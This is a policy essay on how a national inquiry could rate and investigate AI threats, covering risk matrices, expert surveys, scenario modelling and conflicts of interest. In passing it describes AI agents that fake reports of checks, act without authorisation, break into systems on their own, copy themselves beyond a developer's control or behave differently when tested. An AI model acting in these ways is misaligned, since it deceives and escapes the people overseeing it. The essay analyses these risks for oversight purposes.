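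Assessing malicious and accidental risks over different periods causes a problem for AI. If a criminal directs the agent, the break-in is malicious and the government assesses its likelihood over two years. If the agent breaks in on its own, nobody intended harm, and the government would presumably use five years. If the yearly chance is the same in both cases and comes to 3 per cent over two years, it comes to about 7.3 per cent over five (1 − 0.97^2.5). The accident would then be rated one band higher than the crime, although it is no more likely in any given year. The government uses the shorter period for attacks because malicious threats can change quickly. AI changes quickly whether or not a criminal is using it, so an inquiry should use a period of at most two years for every AI threat.

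### How the matrix can mislead

A matrix can rank a small expected loss above a large one. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on the power grid has a 0.9 per cent chance of happening and would cost £9 billion, while a failure of the AI systems that banks use has a 1.1 per cent chance and would cost £1.1 billion. Both costs lie between £1 billion and £10 billion, so both events score 4 for impact. The grid attack scores 2 for likelihood and the bank failure scores 3, so a minister who worked down the matrix would deal with the bank failure first. But the grid attack has an expected loss of £81 million (0.009 × £9 billion), almost seven times the £12.1 million for the bank failure (0.011 × £1.1 billion).

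Risks in the same square can differ even more. A 1 per cent chance of losing £1 billion and a 5 per cent chance of losing £10 billion both score 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, but their expected losses are £10 million and £500 million. Narrower bands would reduce these errors but not remove them.

The top bands have no upper limit, which is a more serious defect for rating AI threats. In 2019 the government's planning figure for an influenza pandemic was 820,000 deaths. Such a pandemic scores 5 on the scale for deaths, the same as a disaster that kills 1,001 people. Human extinction, which some AI researchers fear, would also score 5. Once a threat reaches the top band, the score doesn't help in deciding how much more to spend on it.

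The government also groups some sensitive risks and plots only their average. In the 2025 register, cyberattacks on infrastructure appear as one dot, at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. If an attack on one industry scored 5 for impact and an attack on another scored 1, readers would see a 3 and prepare too little for the first and too much for the second.

An inquiry can avoid most of these problems by printing the estimates themselves beside the scores, and by adding bands above 1,000 deaths.

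### The Australian survey of 64 experts

Australia has no national risk assessment. In August 2025, Greg Sadler, Luke Freeman and colleagues used the British method in a study called the *AI Legislation Stress Test*. They asked 64 people with expertise in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law to rate five threats. *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government by Good Ancestors, the charity behind the study, gives the definitions and most of the results.

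An *unreliable* agent pursues the right goal badly, for example by reporting that it checked a hospital's backups when it invented the result. An agent takes an *unauthorised action* when it competently pursues a goal the user never set. *Open-weight misuse* means removing an open-weight model's safeguards for malicious ends. *Access to dangerous capabilities* covers models that help more people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. *Loss of control* means that a developer can no longer contain a model, perhaps because it has copied itself elsewhere.

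The experts answered three questions about each threat: how likely it was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, how severe that harm could be, and whether the government's current measures were adequate. Moderate harm started at about nine deaths or A$20 million in damage. "Significant" harm started at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and "catastrophic" harm meant more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. The table gives the share of experts who chose each answer.

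| Threat | Moderate harm or worse is likely (55% chance or more) | Harm could be significant or worse | Current measures are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised actions | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The threats that most experts thought likely were not the ones they thought worst. The experts rated loss of control least likely, yet 54 per cent of them judged that it could be catastrophic. Their top priority was access to dangerous capabilities. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist by the study's researchers, reports that the experts put the chance of harm from such access at 40 to 50 per cent and expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage.

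The high likelihood rating for unreliable agents is less alarming than it looks. A large company could suffer A$20 million in damage if a faulty agent lost its records, so 71 per cent of the experts may have been predicting only one bad corporate accident in five years.

A bigger weakness of the design is that the researchers asked about the likelihood of moderate harm or worse, but asked about severity separately. In the British method, both numbers describe the same scenario. The researchers put the likelihood of loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent and wrote that it was comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. But Britain's figure for a pandemic, 5 to 25 per cent, is the chance of a catastrophe, while the Australian figure is the chance of anything from about nine deaths upwards. If one loss of control in ten turned catastrophic, a 15 per cent chance of moderate harm or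 worse would mean a 1.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, which scores 3 rather than 4 on the British scale. If one in a hundred did, the chance would be 0.15 per cent and the score would be 1.

The comparison could still be right. More than half the experts answered "catastrophic" when asked how severe the harm could be, so some may have thought that any real loss of control would be catastrophic. Others may have been naming the worst outcome they could imagine. Asking them how likely catastrophic harm was would have settled it.

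The survey also has smaller limits. The researchers described some of the damage as annual, but the British scale measures a single event. Good Ancestors campaigns for an Australian AI act and helps organise the group Australians for AI Safety, so an official inquiry would need to repeat the survey with experts it had chosen itself. The experts answered about a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and before the Australian government announced mandatory safety requirements for frontier AI companies.

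Sadler argued that sector regulators are best placed to handle AI in medical devices and aircraft, but that nobody is in charge of the wider risks from general-purpose models (Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025)). Most of the 64 experts surveyed agree. An inquiry would have to check their view against the law, since they could be wrong about what regulators are allowed to do.

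A larger international survey avoids the problem with likelihood and severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the answers of 272 experts on 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. An expert who put 3 points on catastrophic was giving a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, which an inquiry could place in a British likelihood band.

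In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated AI risks first assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and then assuming that they made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts expected those efforts to make the harms less severe. A national inquiry could reuse the questions and both assumptions, but it would need to ask people who know the country's own hospitals and power stations.

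### AI as a chronic risk in Britain

The British government listed AI as a chronic risk in its 2025 register and did not put it on the risk matrix. Chronic risks are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 of them in a separate process. The government argues that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for problems that are widespread and have no clear end, so it explores possible futures instead.

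AI was still listed as a chronic risk in July 2026, when the government added seven risks to the register, including interference in democracy (Defence Online (2026)), a cyberattack on water infrastructure and a "digital resilience failure". AI could worsen several of these. The government now requires the owner of each acute risk to show how AI and other chronic risks could aggravate it.

The chronic label suits some AI threats. A slow decline in entry-level jobs, for example, has no starting date, and emergency services cannot respond to it. But an AI agent that disables 20 hospitals in one day fits the government's definition of an acute risk, a discrete event that needs a sudden emergency response. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks, and only the gradual one fits naturally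 on the British list of chronic risks.

The register gives each acute risk a worst-case scenario, a score and an outline of what the emergency services would need, but it gives chronic risks none of these. Hospital managers can use its entry on cyberattacks against the health service to plan for a break-in by criminals. They have no scenario for an attack that an AI model carries out without anyone ordering it, in which there is no criminal to arrest or negotiate with and engineers have to stop a model running on computers abroad.

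The government prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or loss of power, whatever the cause. A hospital that loses its records needs paper forms and extra staff whether the cause is a criminal, an AI agent or a flood. This is a good reason not to write a separate plan for every conceivable AI accident. But generic plans are unlikely to cover finding and shutting down copies of a program that may be working against the responders, because few other emergencies require it.

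When asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not commit either way. In his written answer to Parliament on 25 February 2026, he pointed to the chronic list and to a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in that department, was asked how adequate the current risk modelling for frontier AI was. In his written answer of 5 March, he described the work of the AI Security Institute but did not assess the modelling.

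The government has at least listed the threat, but the department does not appear to have published its AI register, which makes it hard for a hospital to use or an outside expert to correct. Although some secrecy is understandable, the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which gives health hazards worst-case scenarios and scores from 1 to 5, shows that a specialised assessment can be public. An inquiry could ask for the AI register, publish the ratings that would not help an attacker, and propose two or three acute AI scenarios alongside the chronic entry. Adding these scenarios would not need a new method, because the national register already splits flooding into three.

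### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found wrong

Rating a risk as severe does not guarantee good preparation for it. From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, British governments consistently described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, found five major flaws in how they had assessed this risk, all of which could recur in an assessment of AI.

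Officials relied too heavily on a single scenario. In 2019 the government planned for an influenza pandemic that would kill 820,000 people and an outbreak of another new disease that would kill 200. It had no scenario for a pandemic of a disease other than influenza, although earlier coronavirus outbreaks had made one foreseeable. An assessment of AI threats could leave a similar gap if it covered an ordinary ransomware attack and human extinction, but not an AI agent that stops card payments for a week.

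Planning had also focused on coping with illness rather than preventing its spread. The influenza scenario assumed that half the population would fall ill, and Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, called this a failure of "doctrine". The inquiry added that the assessments did not always explain which countermeasures their scenarios assumed. An AI rating with the same omission would be almost useless. If the hospital scenario does not state whether the developer's safeguards work and whether the hospitals have offline backups, nobody can work out how much either helps.

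The assessments mostly treated emergencies one at a time and ignored the harm a response could do. Lockdown was partly responsible for a 25 per cent fall in Britain's economic output between February and April 2020, but nobody had fully assessed that risk beforehand. An AI assessment would also have to count the damage from switching off a model that banks and ambulance services use. The inquiry's fourth criticism was that officials had paid too little attention to long-term risks and to vulnerable people, whose poor health or poverty made both the disease and the response more dangerous for them. In the hospital scenario, vulnerable people would include patients who cannot wait two weeks for dialysis.

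The fifth flaw was that the assessment was only weakly connected to what the country could do. Between 2008 and 2019, the government's risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for the disease SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan, never received one that covered the whole country, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. If an AI inquiry is told of a plan for loss of control, it should ask to see it.

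The inquiry wanted officials to use a range of scenarios and to give less weight to likelihood, because unlikely events need plans too. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government unit responsible from 2016 to 2020, had told it that the unit lacked the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. An AI inquiry would have fewer staff than a government, so it could probably manage only two or three scenarios for each threat.

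The assessment must still consider likelihood, or any imagined disaster could justify spending if it were large enough. One solution is to set a minimum likelihood for including risks, as the government did in 2019 when it left out those with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years. Loss of control would meet that minimum even on a sceptical reading of the Australian survey. If there were a 15 per cent chance of some harm over five years, and only one such case in a thousand were catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe would be 15 in 100,000 over five years, or about 6 in 100,000 over two.

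### Estimating something that has never happened

No country has lost control of an AI system on a large scale, so assessors have no past frequencies from which to estimate how likely this is. They can still break a scenario into steps and estimate the likelihood of each one, assuming the earlier steps have happened. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* maps six kinds of catastrophe in this way, from the first hazard to the final harm.

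The table does the same for the hospital scenario over two years. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal group decides to attack many hospitals | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| It obtains a capable model without safeguards | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| The model takes over one hospital's network | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| The same method works at 19 more hospitals | 5% | 10% | 20% |
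| The hospitals fail to stop it in time | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| **All five steps happen** | **0.1%** | **0.8%** | **5.6%** |

The middle estimates multiply to 0.8 per cent, a likelihood score of 2. The low and high estimates give scores of 1 and 4. None of the individual ranges looks unreasonable, but combined they produce scores that span most of the matrix. A government that published only the score of 2 would give a false impression of precision.

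The full range may exaggerate the uncertainty, because the estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. But a more capable model would make each of the last three steps more likely, so errors in those estimates would tend to go in the same direction. The list of steps could also be incomplete. Assessors who assume that a criminal has to start the attack will miss attacks that an AI agent starts on its own.

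The exercise is useful mainly because it shows where the assessors disagree. Two experts whose final estimates differ fiftyfold may disagree only on the fourth step, how many hospitals share the same weakness. An inquiry can then commission a test of that step, which is much easier than settling how dangerous AI is.

A stress test does not require an estimate of likelihood. The inquiry would give the scenario to the health ministry, the cyber security agency and a few hospitals, and ask them to show what they would do in the first hour, the first day and the second week. Sadler and colleagues offered their own scenarios to regulators and security agencies for this kind of use. The exercise might reveal that two agencies each expect the other to phone the developer. But officials who know it is an exercise may cope better than they would in a real emergency, and success in one scenario is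 weak evidence that they would cope with a different one.

### Keeping ratings up to date

An AI threat rating may go out of date much faster than a flood rating, which can stay useful for years. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone doubled every five months, close to the AI Security Institute's estimate for early 2026, it would grow about 28-fold over a two-year assessment period and roughly 4,000-fold over a five-year one. A risk owner who rates AI threats for the next five years is therefore mostly rating models that nobody has seen yet.

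Even over a short period, a score can be misleading if assessors assume that the likelihood stays constant. In another hypothetical case, an attack has a 0.03 per cent chance of happening each month. Over two years that adds up to about 0.7 per cent, a score of 2. If the monthly chance instead doubles every six months, the total is about 2.7 per cent, a score of 3.

The British government has begun to update its assessments whenever the evidence changes, rather than all at once every few years. For AI, an inquiry could go further and recommend a new rating every three months. It could also recommend *capability triggers*, which are test results that would require a new rating immediately. For example, the government could agree to rate the hospital scenario again as soon as a model that anyone can download breaks into the institute's hardened test network. Ministers would then know in advance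 what counts as a serious change, and would find it harder to explain one away.

A trigger works only if somebody runs the test and the result is trustworthy. A developer might not share its model, or the model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A dangerous ability could also appear in an area with no test. The regular ratings would have to cover these cases.

Frequent changes to risk scores also make long projects hard to plan. A hospital that takes three years to replace its network cannot rewrite its plans every time a score moves from 3 to 4 and back. It would do better to plan for the scenario, which changes slowly, and use the latest score to decide which work to do sooner.

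### Linked threats and divided experts

A risk matrix that plots each threat separately doesn't show how much one threat can raise the chance of another. Suppose a major cyberattack and a wave of false information each have a 2 per cent chance of happening in the next two years. If they are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.04 per cent. But if a cyberattack raises the chance of false information to 50 per cent, because people are frightened and hospital websites are down, the chance of both is 1 per cent, which is 25 times higher.

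AI threats can also share a cause. One powerful model that anyone can download could make cyberattacks, weapons and fraud more likely in the same week. The inquiry should therefore write at least one scenario in which several threats occur together, and identify the people and equipment that more than one plan relies on. It could not analyse every combination, because seven threats form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. It would have to choose the few with the most serious shared weaknesses, and it might choose the wrong ones.

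An average can hide disagreement between experts. If half the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at zero and the other half at 20 per cent, the average is 10 per cent, which none of them believes. In the Australian survey, the median estimate for loss of control was between 10 and 20 per cent, but 18 per cent of the experts put the chance of harm at 55 per cent or more. An inquiry should publish the full range of estimates and ask experts at each end, in a public hearing, which piece of evidence would most change their estimate. Several rounds of questions can resolve disagreements that come from misunderstanding, but can also make experts drift towards the majority, so the inquiry should keep both the first and last answers.

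Ministers do not always have to settle the remaining disagreement before they act. Counting only the £400 million bill, the hospital scenario has an expected loss of about £380,000 at the low estimate and £22 million at the high one. A measure that cost £300,000 and prevented the whole loss would be worth buying on either estimate. If it cost £10 million, the decision would depend on which experts were right.

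## Who sits on the inquiry and how it gets evidence

The choice of an inquiry's members is hard to separate from its supply of evidence. Two inquiries could rate the same hospital break-in very differently if one had members who could read the AI agent's logs and the other had to rely on the developer's account of them.

### Judges, experts, politicians and mixed panels

A judge is a good choice to lead an inquiry into an AI incident. Judges know how to compare conflicting accounts, rule on which documents a company can withhold, and treat people fairly when the findings could end their careers. But they are used to deciding what has already happened, with two sides challenging each other's evidence. An inquiry into a possible future loss of control over AI may have no opposing side that has seen the same evidence, and a judge who waits for courtroom proof may wait too long. A judge may also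 miss an evasive technical answer. For example, an engineer who says that a model "had no internet access" may mean only that nobody gave it access on purpose.

An expert on the inquiry would know what follow-up questions to ask witnesses. However, AI experts belong to rival camps, and someone who has argued for ten years that AI will (or won't) escape human control may find it hard to publicly change their mind. Expertise also doesn't settle how much risk a country should accept. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that ministers must decide this because they answer to parliament, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

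Politicians can start quickly and have to defend their conclusions to voters, but they depend on witnesses for technical knowledge. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had six members from each house. Its chair told three AI experts that members drew on their experience of public and political life, according to a transcript published by Parliament. That experience is more useful for judging what rights people should have than for judging whether a test of a model was sound.

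Politicians may also have made up their minds. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Wired that the committee's October hearing aimed to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). He may be right, but a company could fairly complain that he had reached his conclusion before hearing the evidence.

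A mixed panel is probably best for a threat inquiry. It could have a judge or experienced investigator as chair, two technical members, and someone who has run a hospital or a power network. South Australia's commission comes close, with a former judge, an AI researcher and a technology policy specialist. But because it has only one AI researcher, the other members will tend to defer to that person on technical questions, and none of them is well placed to object.

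### Conflicts of interest

Expertise and company ties can be very hard to separate. Paul Christiano, for example, helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible and headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He still advises the agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its committee overseeing safety at OpenAI (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). An inquiry would want his knowledge but could hardly call him independent of OpenAI.

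The South Australian commissioners' posts are public. Christopher Manning works at Stanford, is a general partner at the investment firm AIX Ventures and is a member of the technical staff at Moonlake AI, according to Information Age. Kate Pounder has worked with OpenAI and sits on several boards, including that of the Tech Policy Design Institute. Iain Ross, the chair, has no listed post at an AI company. He also chairs the Net Zero Economy Authority and helps set interest rates at Australia's central bank.

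The state also has a tie to OpenAI, through a memorandum that covers AI skills, local research and attracting investment. The government that chose the commissioners and will receive their report therefore hopes for OpenAI's investment.

None of this is evidence that a commissioner is biased, but readers would want to know about it when weighing the commission's advice. Suppose the commission considered requiring independent tests before a public hospital could buy an AI model. The cost would burden start-ups more than OpenAI, so an investor in AI start-ups could lose money from the rule.

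There is a strong case for appointing people with ties to AI companies anyway. Manning ran Stanford's AI laboratory from 2018 to 2025 and can probably tell whether a test supports what a company claims. Pounder knows what the industry asks governments for. A panel without such ties might have to rely on the companies' experts to explain the technology, and the industry would then influence the panel through its witnesses instead of its members.

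Ties to a company are also a poor guide to someone's opinions. Christiano thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50%, a view that does not help OpenAI sell its products. Critics can have interests too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who testified to the British committee, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which may benefit if governments demand standards.

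Still, a House of Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to control, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). This can happen without dishonesty, because a person who has spent a career among developers may find a developer's problems easier to imagine than a hospital's.

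### What to do about the conflicts

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest. The Lords committee's report lists its members' interests in an appendix and names the inquiry's staff (House of Lords, 2024). An AI inquiry should ask for more detail. Members should declare any shares and options, paid advice, research grants, and free computing from a developer in the past five years, and any job offers they receive during the inquiry. Disclosure lets readers discount a member's advice, but it doesn't prevent members with conflicts from advising.

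Recusal means a member steps aside from a decision that affects their interests. It works when the interest is narrow. A member who once advised OpenAI could leave the room while the others judged OpenAI's handling of the Medicare portal, but someone with stakes in a dozen AI start-ups would have to step aside from nearly every recommendation.

The British government has faced this question over Matt Clifford, the research agency chair who took a lobbying role at Anthropic. In the September letter that raised the case, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked whether any conflict would be too significant to manage through recusal. An inquiry into AI threats should treat owning shares in a frontier developer, or taking a salary from one, as such a conflict. Anyone in that position should sell the shares or leave the job before joining the panel. Those unwilling to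 do so can still be witnesses.

Recusal also deprives the panel of knowledge. If Manning stepped aside from a decision in South Australia, no AI researcher would be left to help make it. A second technical member with different ties would solve this, and the other members could consult that person when an expert's claim sounded too confident.

The last remedy is a technical staff that works only for the inquiry. Its engineers would draft questions, read logs and check witnesses' claims. Three or four good engineers would probably improve the findings more than an extra eminent commissioner would. They could come from universities, security companies or the AI Security Institute (AISI), although staff on loan from AISI should not assess AISI's own work. Barring them from joining an AI company for a year afterwards would protect their independence, but it would put off good candidates unless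 the inquiry paid them for that year.

### How the British committee took evidence

On 22 September 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta with ten questions on subjects such as compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a release. The committee gave the companies a week to confirm that they would attend a hearing, and wanted written answers before it took place, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

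The hearing took place on 13 October in three panels of about an hour each. The witness list in UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists four researchers on the first panel: Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Adler and Geoffrey Irving. One executive from each company followed, and then Henry de Zoete, the director of AISI, with two senior officials. This order was sensible because the companies had to respond to allegations that MPs had just heard, and MPs already knew what the companies thought of the oversight system when the officials described it.

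The former employees described the culture inside the companies. Kokotajlo told MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements while at OpenAI, and that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous".

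Kokotajlo's claim about unpublished research is the most useful of these because an inquiry can check it by asking for the research. The others are harder to verify and partly out of date. Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 and conceded that its culture may have changed. Kokotajlo had left by June 2024, so neither could describe first-hand how OpenAI handled the break-in at Hugging Face two years later.

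The company witnesses disagreed about binding rules. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said the rules should be mandatory, and Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI agreed that some should be, starting with incident reporting. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind would not endorse a binding framework when MPs asked directly, and said the company's priority was standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed Britain's existing sector regulators. Booth-Smith is also a member of the House of Lords, so a legislator was giving evidence to parliament on behalf of an AI company. He appeared openly in that role, but it shows that an inquiry's witnesses, as well as its panel members, can have conflicts of interest.

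Duff Gordon and Booth-Smith also promised MPs that their companies would act on convincing evidence from the intelligence agencies or AISI that a model was dangerous, but both added that they do not always control a model when another company hosts it (TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*). This qualification matters more than the promise, because a government relying on the developer to switch off a dangerous model also needs to find out who else is running it.

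Duff Gordon told MPs that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not refused enough requests or made enough progress on alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). He offered the decision as proof that OpenAI took safety seriously. It is evidence in OpenAI's favour, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and MPs had no way to tell how near the company had come to releasing the model.

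All four executives worked on policy or held general senior posts. People in these jobs can explain what laws a company wants, but may not know how long the company took to notice an intrusion. When the New York City Council asked Morgan Dwyer, an OpenAI policy chief, about the dismissal of safety researchers, Dwyer had played no part in the decision and didn't know whether they were dismissed for sharing information (Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). Anthropic sent the council the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. An inquiry should ask for the person responsible for the work it is examining, such as whoever is in charge of isolating agents under test, rather than accept whomever the company offers.

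The officials gave the clearest answers. De Zoete said that AISI does not certify models and cannot stop a company from releasing a model that AISI considers dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now. Because these officials would have to use the government's powers themselves, MPs needed little further proof of the limits they described.

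The committee had some difficulty getting AISI to appear. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the committee had asked for a meeting in July, but AISI did not confirm for almost two months and then offered a date when parliament was not sitting.

The committee published its report five weeks after the hearing. Witnesses had conceded several of the ten weaknesses it lists, including a lack of legal powers to inspect models and of mandatory incident reporting, and poor safeguards for models that nobody can recall after release. The committee also found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them.

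The hearing was therefore quick and effective at finding gaps in the law. It revealed much less about what had happened inside the companies, because 11 witnesses shared about three hours and nobody had to produce logs. Most of the remaining work is to test witnesses' accounts against independent evidence, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee plans to do as its inquiry continues.

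### Other sources of evidence

Every source leaves something out, and witnesses often have good reasons for holding it back.

| Source | What it is best for | What people can withhold | Why they might |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written submissions | Problems the inquiry had not thought of | Anything, if the submission is voluntary | Lack of time, or fear of upsetting a supplier |
| Public hearings | Contradictions and promises on the record | Legal advice and, with the chair's agreement, sensitive details | Lawsuits, competitors, attackers |
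| Compelled documents | What a company knew, and when | Legal advice; in practice, records held abroad | Legal privilege, or foreign law |
| Closed sessions | Intelligence about hostile states and criminals | Sources, methods and material from allies | Danger to informants, or an ally's refusal |
| Current and former employees | Where to look for documents | Whatever a contract covers, unless the law overrides it | Fear of dismissal or a lawsuit |
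| The inquiry's own tests | Whether a claim about a model is true | Unreleased models and versions without safeguards | Trade secrets, or a foreign government's request |

South Australia plans to use public submissions, community forums, surveys, industry roundtables and targeted consultations, according to The Queenslander. An open call for submissions may bring in the hospital's IT manager, but it favours organisations with staff to write long documents, which AI now makes very easy to produce. The British committee has instead chosen to issue separate calls with specific questions. A direct letter can be better still. The Treasury Committee wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier AI on 25 June and received a reply dated 16 July (UK Parliament's *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026)).

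Documents written at the time are usually more reliable than memories, so an inquiry that can compel people to hand over documents should start with incident timelines, minutes of safety meetings and drafts of blocked research. It should check logs against records kept by someone else, such as a cloud provider, because some of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were fake.

Closed sessions could have helped the British committee. While the company executives were testifying, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in a speech that of all the ways AI could be misused, he gave most weight to its potential to help make biological weapons, although this had not yet happened. MPs learned MI5's conclusion but not its basis. In a closed session, members with security clearance could ask whether the agency had seen people attempt this or was inferring the risk from what the models can do.

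Testing models can settle some disagreements between witnesses, provided the inquiry can get access to the models. In autumn 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. AISI has since received the latest models from several developers, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

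An inquiry should therefore plan its tests around open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, and treat access to closed models as a bonus. When a developer refuses access, the inquiry can publish the refusal and the reason. British MPs asked the government to do this in 2024, after suggestions that some developers had not let AISI test models before release (UK Parliament's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*).

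### Companies beyond the reach of a summons

All four companies accepted the British committee's invitation. They have staff in Britain and reasons to stay on good terms with its government, and refusing would have looked bad so soon after the summer's break-ins. A lesser-known developer with no British office could have ignored the invitation.

Even an American authority cannot count on American companies to attend its hearings. Meta agreed to attend a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena.

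An inquiry abroad can use the sworn testimony of the council's witnesses. For example, it could compare Dwyer's statement in New York that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can control them with what the company tells the inquiry. It could also ask a legislative committee in the developer's home country to put a question on its behalf. Neither approach is as good as a summons, and both depend on the interest of another country's legislators. Where gaps in the evidence remain, the inquiry's report should state which facts rest only on the company's account.

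### Confidentiality agreements and whistleblowers

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies published an open letter about AI's risks. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated (NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'*).

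Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff stood to lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that Jacob Hilton, a former employee who signed the letter, warned that staff might still fear being sacked and sued.

That fear is still reasonable. About two weeks before the British hearing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They alleged the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property. The public evidence doesn't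 show who is right, but either way an OpenAI employee would hesitate to contact an inquiry.

Two of the three people the company dismissed had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They were not on the British committee's witness list, though they could have told the committee about an event that the former employees on the list had not seen from inside. An inquiry should seek out such people early and also hear the company's reasons for dismissing them.

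The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* says a good law would forbid companies to stop staff from telling the government about broken public commitments or significant risks to public welfare, even if those risks are legal. The law would protect contractors and interns as well as employees, cancel any part of a confidentiality agreement that prevented such reports, and let whistleblowers share possible trade secrets with oversight bodies. The New York City Council is considering going further by giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay (The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*). A reward could bring forward people who expect never to work in the industry again, but it would also give company lawyers a way to attack their honesty.

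Some company secrets deserve protection. If someone published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, a criminal could run the model without safeguards. This is a reason to let employees disclose secrets to an inquiry but not to the public.

An inquiry cannot pass such a law, but it can reduce the danger to witnesses by ordering them to give evidence. In Britain, a confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse a witness from obeying a statutory inquiry's order, so a nervous witness may prefer an order to an invitation. The Murray-Darling whistleblowers in South Australia wanted such an order. However, an American employer could still dismiss the witness, and an American court might side with the employer.

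Employees also need a way to contact the inquiry without using a work phone or computer. Inquiry staff can ask an employee which document to request, rather than ask for a copy, and then demand it from the company along with fifty others so that the request does not reveal the source. If only four people worked on an incident, even a paraphrase of what one of them said may identify that person, and the inquiry may have to withhold the point until it can prove it from documents.

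### Publishing a finding without publishing an attack

Suppose the inquiry's engineers discover that an AI agent can take over a hospital's whole network from the reception computer. Criminals can use the method if the report describes it, but leaving out the finding altogether would mean other hospitals won't know to check.

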